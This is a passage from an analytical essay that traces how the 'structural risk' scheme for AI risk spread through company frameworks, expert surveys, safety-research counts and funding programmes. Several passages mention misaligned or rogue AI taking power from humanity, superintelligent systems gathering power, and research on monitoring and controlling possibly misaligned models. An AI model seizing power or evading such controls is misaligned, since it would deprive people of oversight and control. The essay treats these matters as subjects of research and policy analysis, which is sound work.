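Shah and colleagues left out mistakes because they expected ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of them. Testing and similar precautions already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and the researchers thought such precautions should work about as well for AI. More capable systems should also make fewer mistakes. For the remaining risk, they suggested keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking that each action is safe before the system takes it, and deploying systems in stages, as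 with self-driving cars.

This argument works only if people keep taking the precautions. Shah and colleagues recognised that armed forces might not, since competitive pressure could lead them to deploy AI despite the risks. The 2019 article had made the same point using Bob Work's remarks on autonomous weapons. So Shah and colleagues' case for leaving out mistakes depends partly on structural risks, which their paper also leaves out.

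Their reasons for leaving out structural risks were mostly practical. They considered this a much bigger category than the others, in which each risk often needs its own approach. The remedies often require new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone, and deciding what counts as a solution may take a wider political discussion. They still thought technical work could help, because if engineers learn to train models to meet any standard they are given, a regulator can hold models to standards that are hard to state precisely.

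This fits the division-of-labour view, but the practical argument is more convincing for some structural risks than for others. An AI company can do little about an unstable nuclear balance. But it decides when to release its own systems and how much to test them first, and it can support rules that would also bind its competitors.

### The headings other companies use

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the serious risks of AGI as "misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, lists human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption, replacing accidents with misaligned AI. The later statement does not credit the 2019 article, and neither does the sentence listing the three risks in the earlier one.

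OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both moved from "accident" to "misalignment", but OpenAI defines the term more broadly. It counts any behaviour that is out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent, including actions on a user's behalf that have unintended bad consequences. The AI system that burned out a transmission line would probably be misaligned by this definition, whereas Shah and colleagues called that case a mistake. OpenAI's term therefore covers nearly everything that "accident" used to cover, while Google DeepMind's covers only part of it.

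OpenAI also defines misuse broadly, as the use of AI in ways that violate "laws and democratic values", including censorship and surveillance as well as fraud. This is closer to the 2019 article's "unethical manner" than to Google DeepMind's definition, in which a user acts against the developer's intent. If a company built a surveillance system under government pressure, OpenAI's definition would cover the result, but Google DeepMind's might not, since the developer would have intended it.

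Societal disruption only partly overlaps with structural risk. OpenAI's examples are effects of AI on society: rising social tension and inequality, changes in dominant values, and the danger that authoritarian states will pull ahead of democracies if they make better use of AGI. The category does not cover how competition might lead AI companies to take risks, which was the other half of the 2019 argument. However, fear of authoritarian states pulling ahead could itself lead a company or country to hurry.

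OpenAI acknowledged that many solutions to societal disruption will need "complex coordination and shared responsibility", and it thought societies should decide democratically which trade-offs to accept. Its own main contribution is iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable systems so that people have time to adapt. One company can choose to do this, but how much time people get also depends on how fast other companies release their systems. OpenAI also promised to propose policies and make voluntary commitments. In April 2026 it published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which discusses waves of job losses and misuse of AI by governments and others, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026). OpenAI thus treated job losses, which were on the structural list in 2019, as a subject for public policy.

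The policies that companies use to decide whether a model is safe enough to release instead sort risks by what the model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In 2024, METR had found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Its examples of these abilities were helping to develop biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, replicating without human help, and automating AI research.

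These thresholds apply to one model at a time, and the company that owns the model has to respond. If AI made submarines easier to find, for instance, it could weaken nuclear deterrence without reaching any of the thresholds METR gave as examples. The policies are still partly the result of collective action, since sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them, and four more have since joined. This shared promise is an example of the collective norms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended, even though each company promised to examine only its own models.

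Some academic writing on AGI still uses only two headings, misalignment and misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argued that the two risks are in tension. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one would do what its operators wanted, so anyone who controlled it could use it to dominate everyone else. They thought many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely by making systems more useful to whoever controls them.

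Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument needs a third consideration, because the severity of the trade-off depends on who controls AGI and what restrains them. They discussed this in a section on social factors and concluded that good governance seemed essential, but they did not make these factors a category of risk. They had some contact with the literature on structural risk, since a footnote cites *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, the 2022 paper that had discussed the three-part scheme. By treating social conditions as shaping both of the other risks, they came closer to the structural perspective than OpenAI did with a separate heading.

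Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the line between misuse and misalignment. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he argued that once AI systems act as agents, misusing one will mostly consist of telling it to act on its own. Misuse and misalignment would then look much the same, and he doubted that the first instruction was the right basis for dividing up threats. Shah and colleagues kept the distinction because a company can refuse access to a hostile user but has to oversee a hostile system. This disagreement is about whether the adversary is the human or the machine, whereas a structural risk need not involve an adversary.

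| Source | Headings | What happened to "accident" | Place given to structural causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Split between misalignment and mistakes | A separate area, out of scope |
| OpenAI, earlier statement | Misuse, drastic accidents, societal disruption | Kept | Societal disruption |
| OpenAI, later statement | Human misuse, misaligned AI, societal disruption | Replaced by misaligned AI, broadly defined | Effects on society, but not pressure on developers |
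| METR, on the policies of Anthropic and other companies | Dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Not a heading | None among the examples |
| Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung | Misalignment, misuse | Replaced by misalignment | Social factors that affect both risks |

### What safety researchers thought likely in 2020

Headings do not show how seriously researchers take a risk. An older survey gives some indication. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported answers from 75 of the 135 safety and governance researchers they had contacted in August 2020. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and then to say how likely it was that each of these had been the cause:

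- a single hostile AI system that quickly became able to take over the world;
- many AI systems that had accidentally learned to seek influence;
- AI systems that pursued goals which are easy to measure instead of what people actually care about;
- a war between humans that developments in AI had made worse;
- deliberate misuse of AI;
- something else.

War was the closest of these to a structural risk. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett referred respondents to Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for an account of it. They excluded catastrophes caused by such a war from the misuse scenario, and so separated war from misuse much as the 2019 article did. Schuett later used all three of the article's headings in 2022.

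Respondents did not clearly favour any one scenario. The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 per cent for "something else". Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one of them. The median respondent gave a combined 50 per cent to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals.

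The published summary does not compare technical and governance researchers. The blogger Scott Alexander described the unpublished full version in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. He reported that people tended slightly to worry most about scenarios close to their own work. Policy researchers were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, and technical researchers about failing to solve hard optimisation problems. Alexander found the graphs hard to read but estimated the difference as roughly 10 versus 15 per cent.

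If that is right, technical researchers considered war nearly as likely to cause a catastrophe as their colleagues in governance did. This counts against a strong version of the confinement view, that structural risk hardly occurred to technical researchers. But the evidence is limited. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett named mostly research institutes, and no AI company, as examples of the organisations in their sample. They also acknowledged that their scenarios overlapped. They asked what might go wrong, not what anyone should do about it, so a researcher could have given war a high probability and still thought that other people should work on it.

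### Where research effort went

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) came closer to measuring what companies work on by counting publications. The researchers searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a preprint server, for safety research the companies had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each of the 80 papers they found to the one category that fitted it best.

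Four categories accounted for 69 of the papers: 31 were on better ways of using human feedback to train models, 19 on mechanistic interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model), 10 on robustness and 9 on testing for dangerous capabilities. No papers were on multi-agent safety, which Delaney and colleagues defined as understanding and reducing risks from interactions between AI systems. Google DeepMind in particular had published papers about how AI agents interact, but Delaney and colleagues did not count any of them as multi-agent safety research.

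These figures don't measure the companies' total work on structural risk, because Delaney and colleagues included only research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large risks of "misuse or accident". They left out what they called systemic AI safety, which tries to reduce risk by changing the contexts in which AI systems operate. Guest had also co-written the 2023 paper that mentioned structural risk in a footnote and left it out of scope. So people who know the scheme sometimes exclude structural work when they count safety research.

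The count of zero for multi-agent safety is more informative, since that category was within scope. Delaney and colleagues suggested an explanation based on incentives, in effect applying the structural perspective to safety research. They asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to study it. They did not expect the incentives for multi-agent safety to become much stronger, and thought it might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities supported it.

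A topic with no papers can gain attention quickly, though. Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, for example by monitoring them and limiting their access. Less than a year after the period they studied, Shah and colleagues made such measures their second line of defence against misalignment. But a company can monitor its own models without anyone else's cooperation and has obvious reasons to do so. It can't control how its systems interact with competitors' systems in the same way.

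Conference papers show a similar pattern up to 2026. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and mid-2026, according to a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of all accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Interpretability accounted for 657 of the safety papers, multi-agent safety for 45, and policy and governance for 26. The low figure for governance is unsurprising, since machine learning conferences are not the natural place to publish research on institutions. Multi-agent safety made up only about 2 per cent, although it lends itself to experiments.

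A study's results depend heavily on what it counts as safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) included research on reliability and found 1,178 papers from five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025. A study with a broader definition than Delaney and colleagues used could well find more research on the conditions in which people use AI.

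Some work on those conditions goes by other names. Shah and colleagues recommended using AI to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them, and classed this as a defence against misuse. It would also make attack less advantageous relative to defence, a balance that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had worried about in cyberspace. Delaney and colleagues gave AI-assisted cyber defence as an example of systemic safety, and traced the idea to an influential 2022 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The same project can therefore count as work on misuse in one paper and as work on the wider environment in another, and a search for "structural" would miss it in both.

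### Multi-agent risk and gradual disempowerment

Technical researchers had already developed their own terms for parts of structural risk. In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote about multi-multi alignment, the problem of aligning many AI systems with many people. Shah and colleagues observed that they would class most harms from failures of multi-multi alignment as structural risks. This partly supports the relabelling view, because one technical team recognised another's idea as structural, but it does not show that Critch and Krueger got the idea from the 2019 article.

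Shah and colleagues also placed gradual disempowerment, a more recent term, under structural risks, citing a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. The worry is that AI systems will take over more and more political and economic responsibilities until humanity has lost control of its future. This could happen without a malicious user and without any system disobeying its developer. If one company keeps people in charge of its purchasing while its competitors hand the job to cheaper, faster AI systems, it loses customers, and the economy ends up about as automated as it would have been anyway. Bernardi and colleagues used a similar example in 2024. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described in general terms this kind of situation, where one company's restraint makes little difference.

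Technical researchers may be able to study problems of this kind. In a passage on the benefits of AGI, Shah and colleagues described Concordia, software for filling a simulated world with AI agents that have learned about social life from large amounts of text. Researchers can watch how the agents treat one another, then change the conditions and run the simulation again. Shah and colleagues suggested using it to study markets, the spread of misinformation and what makes people cooperate. Researchers could also use it to test whether a liability rule or a shared safety standard changes what competing developers do, although simulated companies may not respond to pressure as real ones would. Google DeepMind therefore had a tool that could supply the experiments missing from the 2019 article, but Shah and colleagues presented it as an aid to social science and left approaches to structural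 risk for future work.

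## Whether later three-part schemes derive from the 2019 article

A later scheme that lists a third category alongside misuse and accidents counts as adoption of the three-part scheme only if its writers got the idea, directly or indirectly, from Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

The best evidence that a scheme derives from the article is a citation where the writers introduce their categories. A shared author or adviser shows only that the writers could have got the idea from the article. Distinctive wording can also help, but the word "structural" is too common in social science to count for much. It would count for more if a scheme repeated the article's complaint that analysts look only at the last step in a causal chain, or its claim that AI will "both shape and be shaped by" its environment. A scheme with none of this evidence may still derive from the article, because people forget where they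 met an idea. Two of these kinds of evidence link Shah and colleagues' four areas to the article, since they cited it and Dafoe worked on both.

### Papers that build on the article openly

The schemes that most clearly derive from the 2019 article come from people who study national security, the field that Lawfare's readers follow. One is *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, who all worked at the National Intelligence University, an American government institution. It sorts the main medium-term and long-term risks into misuse, accidents, agential risks and structural risks. It defines agential risks as those from AI agents that develop their own strategies for reaching a goal and may pursue the wrong one.

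They cited the 2019 article for both accidents and structural risks, and quoted its statement that AI technologies shape their environments and are shaped by them. The quotation omits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description of those environments as "often competitive".

The four categories closely match those Google DeepMind published in 2025, with "agential" in place of misalignment and "accidents" in place of mistakes. Both groups had read the 2019 article and were thinking about systems that choose their own means to an end. That is enough to explain why they split the accident category in a similar place, so the likeness does not show that one group copied the other.

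Kilian and colleagues also ran a survey to build scenarios of the future. They described advanced AI along 14 dimensions, such as how quickly it arrives and who develops it, and gave each dimension several possible conditions, 47 in all. They asked people to rate each condition's likelihood and its impact on security and stability. They approached universities, AI companies, risk analysts in defence and intelligence, and forums on AI alignment, and received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. Some respondents came from leading AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI.

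One dimension asked which kind of risk would dominate, and its conditions were the three headings of the 2019 article, with "failure" standing for accidents. On a scale from 0 to 1, structural risk scored lowest on both measures:

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Failure | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Structural | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Arms race (from a separate dimension) | 0.86 | 0.67 |

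The arms race had the second-highest impact score in the survey, just behind a very fast arrival of advanced AI at 0.88. Respondents rated structural risk low as a category but rated one of its main examples very high. Perhaps "structural" was too abstract to bring a disaster to mind, or perhaps they thought an arms race would do its damage by causing failures and misuse. Either way, a survey question only about "structural risk" could understate how much people worry about its causes.

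These figures are rough. The likelihoods of the three dominant risks add up to almost 2, so they can't be the probabilities that each one will dominate. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge every condition independently. They also found that people new to the field gave scores that varied widely.

In 2024, Kilian adapted two groups of risks from *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* and added a third, feedback loops. The original two were AI risks that have structural causes and risks from outside AI that AI helps to cause.

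Kilian's example of a structural cause is programmers' custom of sharing their work openly, which could lead a developer to release a powerful model before anyone has found its flaws. His examples of AI changing society include social media algorithms, which may gradually shift users' preferences towards more extreme content. In a feedback loop, the two kinds of cause reinforce each other. Companies hurry to stay ahead of competitors, governments invest more because they fear falling behind other countries, and the extra money makes companies hurry more. He also argued that distrust between the United States and China had led to American restrictions on chips, which encouraged a black market and sped up China's own chip production.

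This adds to the 2019 article, which asked separately how AI affects structure and how structure affects AI. If the two effects influence each other, an analyst who studies only one direction will underestimate the risk. But the loops also make the groups hard to separate, and Kilian acknowledged "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". His category is also very wide. He gave the use of AI to design a biological weapon as an example of an AI system cause, although it would count as misuse in most other schemes.

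Kilian also proposed studying structural risk quantitatively, with an index that would track how fast AI spreads, how deeply companies and armed forces build it into their work, whether policy keeps up, and how much people depend on it. Researchers could use the index to set up a simulation in which companies, states and malicious individuals follow simple rules, and run it thousands of times under different policies. The paper gives a design for the index and the simulation but no results from either, so it only begins to supply the experiments that the 2019 article lacked.

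Kilian thought that research into the dynamics of structural risk "remains limited", with exceptions in nuclear deterrence and rapid social change. He advocated more such research, so he had some reason to emphasise the gap. But he was also well placed to know whether many people had built on the article in the five years since its publication.

### The International AI Safety Report

The most prominent three-group list is in the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that governments began after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated experts to advise him. The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

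Bengio and colleagues did not credit these categories to anyone where they introduced them. In a footnote, they define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of very capable AI across society and the economy, and note that EU law uses the term differently, for risks of "large-scale harm" from general-purpose models. A biological attack planned with AI could therefore be a systemic risk under EU law but malicious use in the report. Their definition does not mention incentives or use the 2019 article's distinctive wording. The phrase "malicious use" appears in the title of Brundage and colleagues' 2018 report, but it is too common to show that anyone borrowed it.

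Dafoe was also one of about 70 informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, as were Miles Brundage and Ben Garfinkel, whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe had thanked in 2019, and Jess Whittlestone, who helped write *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. GovAI reviewed it too. The idea could easily have reached the writers, but informal reviewers comment on other people's drafts. The previous edition had already used the same three groups, so the 2026 reviewers are poor evidence of where those groups came from.

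The 2025 edition resembles the 2019 article more closely. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the systemic risks in that edition included labour market disruption, market concentration and threats to privacy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used the same three social and economic examples, calling them labour displacement, monopoly and the erosion of privacy.

The shared examples are weak evidence of influence, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe attributed them to other researchers who had already linked AI to these outcomes. The 2019 article added only that the mechanisms were structural. Anyone who surveyed the same research could have found the same examples. The 2025 edition also included environmental damage, copyright infringement and the gap between countries in AI research, none of which is in the 2019 article.

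The third group may instead have come from the summit that led to the series. The declaration governments issued at Bletchley Park emphasised misuse, control and cybersecurity in frontier AI, and also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. A report that had to serve all those governments would have needed a group for the wider effects.

The two schemes also classify some of the same concerns differently. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and its systemic group has only two sections, on labour markets and human autonomy.

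| Concern in the 2019 article | Place in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Job losses | Systemic risks |
| Monopoly | No section of its own, though systemic in 2025 |
| Erosion of privacy | Outside the narrower scope, though systemic in 2025 |
| AI helping attackers more than defenders in cyberspace | Malicious use |
| Weaker nuclear deterrence | No section of its own |
| Pressure to put speed before safety | Challenges of managing risk |

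Only one of the six concerns is still in the group that most resembles structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated an advantage for attackers in cyberspace as a pressure on all states, including defensive ones. Bengio and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and discussed the question in relation to criminals and state-linked attackers.

Some systemic risks pass the 2019 article's counterfactual test better than others. If one employer refuses to replace its staff with AI, competitors may still do so, and total job losses may be much the same. But a developer can stop its own copyright infringement by paying for the books and pictures it uses to train a model. Human autonomy is a mixed case. Bengio and colleagues reported early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people trust its answers too readily. A person could partly avoid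 these effects by using AI less. Kilian, however, treated the loss of human choice as structural because businesses and governments have incentives to hand over more and more decisions.

The pressure to put speed before safety fits the structural idea best, but it is not in the report's third group. Bengio and colleagues discussed it in the chapter on managing risk, as one reason developers and governments find risk hard to manage. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first in the series, came closer to the 2019 argument by separating risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", defined as conditions that contribute to several risks. Competition between AI companies fits this definition well, since it could make both accidents and misuse more likely. An analyst who listed such factors would do much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had recommended,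 without needing a third category of risk.

### Where other schemes put competition

Other writers also kept competition separate from their main list of dangers. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) divides risks into two tiers. The first lists ways people might come to deploy a misaligned AI system too powerful for humanity to stop, such as by failing to recognise that it is misaligned. The second lists "hazardous social conditions" that make such deployment more likely, the first of which is an unsafe race between developers.

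In such a race, two teams hope to gain wealth or power by deploying powerful AI first. Both may understand the danger, but each is tempted to take money and people away from safety work in order to beat the other. Critch and Krueger concluded that the remedy was to reduce these incentives. Their argument is almost the same as the one published in the 2019 article a year earlier, but this resemblance is poor evidence that they drew on the article. They noted that Nick Bostrom had argued in 2014, and Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in 2016, that races make these dangers worse, so anyone who had read those works could have known the idea without seeing the Lawfare article.

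*The AI Risk Spectrum* treats races as a "risk amplifier", separate from its three categories of misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It describes how a company that spends less on safety pressures its competitors to do the same, and how public companies, which need to show investors progress every quarter, have little time for safety work that may take years to produce results. In the 2019 article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained the Uber crash by similar pressures. The part of the later scheme that most resembles their account of developers is therefore outside its three categories.

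*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, does make races a category. It has four sources of catastrophe and matches each with a kind of cause:

- malicious use, which has an intentional cause;
- AI races, which have an "environmental/structural" cause;
- organisational risks, such as a poor safety culture, which have an accidental cause;
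- rogue AIs, which have an internal cause.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's scheme is closer to the 2019 scheme than the *International AI Safety Report*'s is, in both wording and substance. Its structural heading covers how competition affects the development of AI, the half of the 2019 argument that Bengio and colleagues left out of their third group. But Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside called all four causes "proximate", meaning close to the harm, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe had wanted analysts to look further back along the causal chain. The use of "environmental" and "structural" together makes it plausible that the scheme derives from the 2019 article, which used both words to explain its idea. It doesn't establish this, because they are also the obvious words for a cause that lies in people's surroundings.

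### A list of 24 risks

Some researchers stopped grouping all risks under a few causes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used 24 categories. Peter Slattery and colleagues had developed these by combining 74 existing frameworks, and found that most of the 1,725 risks in those frameworks fitted one of the categories. The list has separate entries for "competitive dynamics", power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment, rather than a single heading for structural risk.

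Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 to find out which risks deserved attention first. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each risk, experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

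Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race in which AI developers or states build and deploy systems quickly to gain an advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe ones. Experts gave this risk an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 if companies and governments carried on as usual, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competitive dynamics would lead to catastrophic harm (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6), compared with 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities.

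Experts also considered a scenario in which people took pragmatic steps to reduce the risks. They still gave five risks, including power centralisation and inequality and unemployment, more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but they put competitive dynamics between 5 and 10 per cent. They therefore seem to have thought that practical measures could weaken a race considerably. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had been less confident, though they believed that countries had sometimes cooperated to do so.

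The percentages for different risks can't be added together, because experts could reasonably have counted the same disaster under more than one risk. For example, if a race led a company to release a system that terrorists used to make a weapon, the disaster could fall under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues also warned that their thresholds might not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that the results describe what experts believe rather than how often such disasters happen.

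A large group of experts in the study judged a structural cause to be as severe as any other risk on the list, without using the three-part scheme. This supports the relabelling view's claim that the idea became common, but it is not evidence that the 2019 article was the reason.

The study also shows why shared names can be weak evidence that one scheme came from another. At least six of its authors helped write the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, including two of that edition's chapter leads, Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray. The report, published in February, sorts risks into three groups, while the study, published in June, uses 24. They contributed to the study's investigation, but a small core team designed it. If even authors can work with a scheme that others chose, Dafoe's place among 70 informal reviewers is little evidence of where the three groups came from.

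A paper can cite the 2019 article without adopting its three-part scheme. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites it but examines six risks, including cyberattacks, gradual loss of control and geopolitical risk. It describes each along seven dimensions, one of which is intent, and then traces the steps from an initial hazard to the final harm. Tracing the whole chain is in the spirit of the 2019 article, but intent no longer determines a risk's category.

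### What a citation count would miss

There seems to be no count of the article's citations by field as of October 2026, but at least seven papers cite it. Kilian wrote two of them for readers concerned with national security and the future. Schuett's is about European law, and Guest and colleagues wrote theirs to advise governments and foundations. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* and the paper with seven dimensions are about catastrophic or existential risk in general. Only the seventh, from Google DeepMind, is mainly about technical methods. This fits the confinement view, though the papers came up in a search for structural risk and are not a fair sample of everyone who read the article.

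A proper citation count would also have problems. Databases built around journals handle magazine articles and web pages unevenly, and the 2019 article appears both in Lawfare and on GovAI's website, so a database might split its citations between two records or miss some. Small citation errors add to the problem. Kilian's reference list misspells Dafoe's first name as "Allen", and his text cites a 2022 work by Zwetsloot that is missing from the list.

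A citation database would usually leave out forum posts, course readings and company statements, which matter more for the 2019 article than they would for a journal article. It would also miss people who learned about structural risk second-hand. Someone who cited only *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* would not add to the article's citation count, even though that post took most of its points from Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

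## Whether funders used the scheme or paid for work on structural causes

No major funder of AI safety appears to sort its grants into accidents, misuse and structural risk. Funders name kinds of risk when they explain why AI worries them, and several have listed a third kind. But they divide their money by kind of work, such as technical research, policy or training, so finding out how much they spend on structural causes requires going through the grants one at a time.

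### What funders call the risks

In 2016 Karnofsky gave three reasons why Open Philanthropy was less likely to fund work on "other risks", by which he meant risks from the widespread use of AI. He expected these risks to develop gradually, so people could respond along the way. He also thought they would do less extreme damage than misuse or accidents, and already received somewhat more attention. He called this judgement tentative.

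His reasons fit his main example, jobs lost to automation, but fit an arms race much less well. However, Karnofsky had discussed racing under accidents, so a grant to discourage racing would have counted as accident prevention by his headings. Nine years later, Shah and colleagues made the point about gradualness part of one of their definitions of structural risk.

Funders also had a list of accident research problems to fund. When Amodei and colleagues published a paper describing five such problems in June 2016, Karnofsky recommended it as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to support. Four of the paper's six authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation. Funders had no such list for structural causes, and the Lawfare article did not provide one.

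Open Philanthropy's general description of the programme gave the dangers as "misuse, accidents, or harmful societal effects", and still did in May 2024. The list resembles the three-part scheme, but Karnofsky had listed much the same three groups before the Lawfare article existed. "Societal effects" also covers what AI does to the world but not what competition does to the people building it. By March 2026 the funder had become Coefficient Giving and changed its list to misuse, accidents and loss of control, with everything else left as other problems, according to a copy of its page in Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy*.

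By November 2025, the funder's chief executive and president, Berger and Oehlsen, had set out their thinking more fully in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They described three ways AI could lead to disaster: extreme misuse, loss of control over AI agents, and rapid change that strains institutions. Under the third, they worried that military and information systems might change too fast for other countries to react, so that a crisis could escalate by mistake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made a similar point about nuclear deterrence. But when Berger and Oehlsen said they focus on the risks with the highest stakes, their only examples were catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

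They also made structural arguments without using the word "structural". One of their arguments for philanthropy in this field was that companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety. Their grants, however, fund three kinds of work: finding out what AI systems can do, designing safeguards, and building up people and institutions.

The main text of their essay does not mention the Lawfare article. Neither does the main text of Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), an earlier account of the same funder's governance grants. This is a little surprising, because those grants helped pay for GovAI and CSET, the institutions behind the scheme.

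Smaller funders also describe their work by field. The Long-Term Future Fund gave small grants to individuals and new projects. It made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and 2026, when EA Funds announced that the fund was closing. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, focuses mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance. It aims mostly to reduce global catastrophic risks from AI, whatever their cause.

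The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a partial exception, because many of the measures favoured by its donor, Jaan Tallinn, would change the incentives of every developer at once. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide for grant seekers, lists speed limits, liability laws and veto committees among his priorities. A speed limit that binds all developers removes much of the reason to hurry, and a liability law makes a reckless release more expensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had recommended measures of this type, though the guide's summary of Tallinn's priorities uses none of their headings. His list also includes off-switches, which instead deal with a system that misbehaves. The fund gave about $35 million in 89 grants in 2025, but the guide does not divide that sum by type of measure.

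Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that gave about $30 million in 2025, comes closer to sorting by risk. According to the same guide, its AI safety work focuses on preventing misuse, on cooperation between advanced AI systems, and on the welfare of AI systems.

### Calls for work on wider causes

Some funders have paid for research on wider causes of AI risk under other names. In October 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, invited proposals on "systemic AI safety". The institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defined this as understanding and reducing the broader risks to society from deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". The programme began with £4 million and was due to grow to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. More than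 300 applicants competed for 20 grants of up to £200,000 each.

The AI Security Institute seems to have got the idea from somewhere other than the Lawfare article. Its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* names the field's sources as sociotechnical research, which studies AI together with the people who use it, and safety science, the branch of engineering that studies how to make whole systems and infrastructure safer. In the Lawfare article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew mainly on political science and international relations.

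The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, offered up to $4 million for work on concentration of power and reviewed proposals in two rounds in July and October 2024. It made 13 awards, according to its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. One topic it suggested was how to design incentives so that companies spread the benefits of AI instead of maximising profit. It wanted applicants to learn from the failure to constrain earlier industries, such as fossil fuels. One award went towards a framework for deciding when American agencies should weigh national security in antitrust cases about AI.

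The 2019 article gave monopoly as an example of structural risk, so a large part of this programme counts as work on that category. But the institute's definition of concentration of power also included governments that use AI for surveillance, which most schemes would call misuse, and superintelligent systems that gather power for themselves, which is misalignment. Another award was for research on safeguards that users cannot remove from openly released models, which is a defence against misuse.

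The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems and people, listed 12 grants (2024) and then five more (2025). Eleven of the 17 were in dollars and totaled about $3.1 million. The other six were in pounds, euros and Swedish kronor.

Such research can bear on structural risk. Wolfram Barfuss at the University of Bonn, for example, received a grant of €172,000 and studies when AI agents learn to cooperate although nobody designed them to. He uses public goods games, in which each player does best by contributing nothing but everyone loses if nobody contributes. Developers who would all be safer if they all slowed down face a similar choice. The 2019 article had called for social scientists and historians, but only two of the 17 grants went to researchers on peace and conflict. Those grants, to researchers at Uppsala University and the Stockholm International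 Peace Research Institute, came to about a million kronor together.

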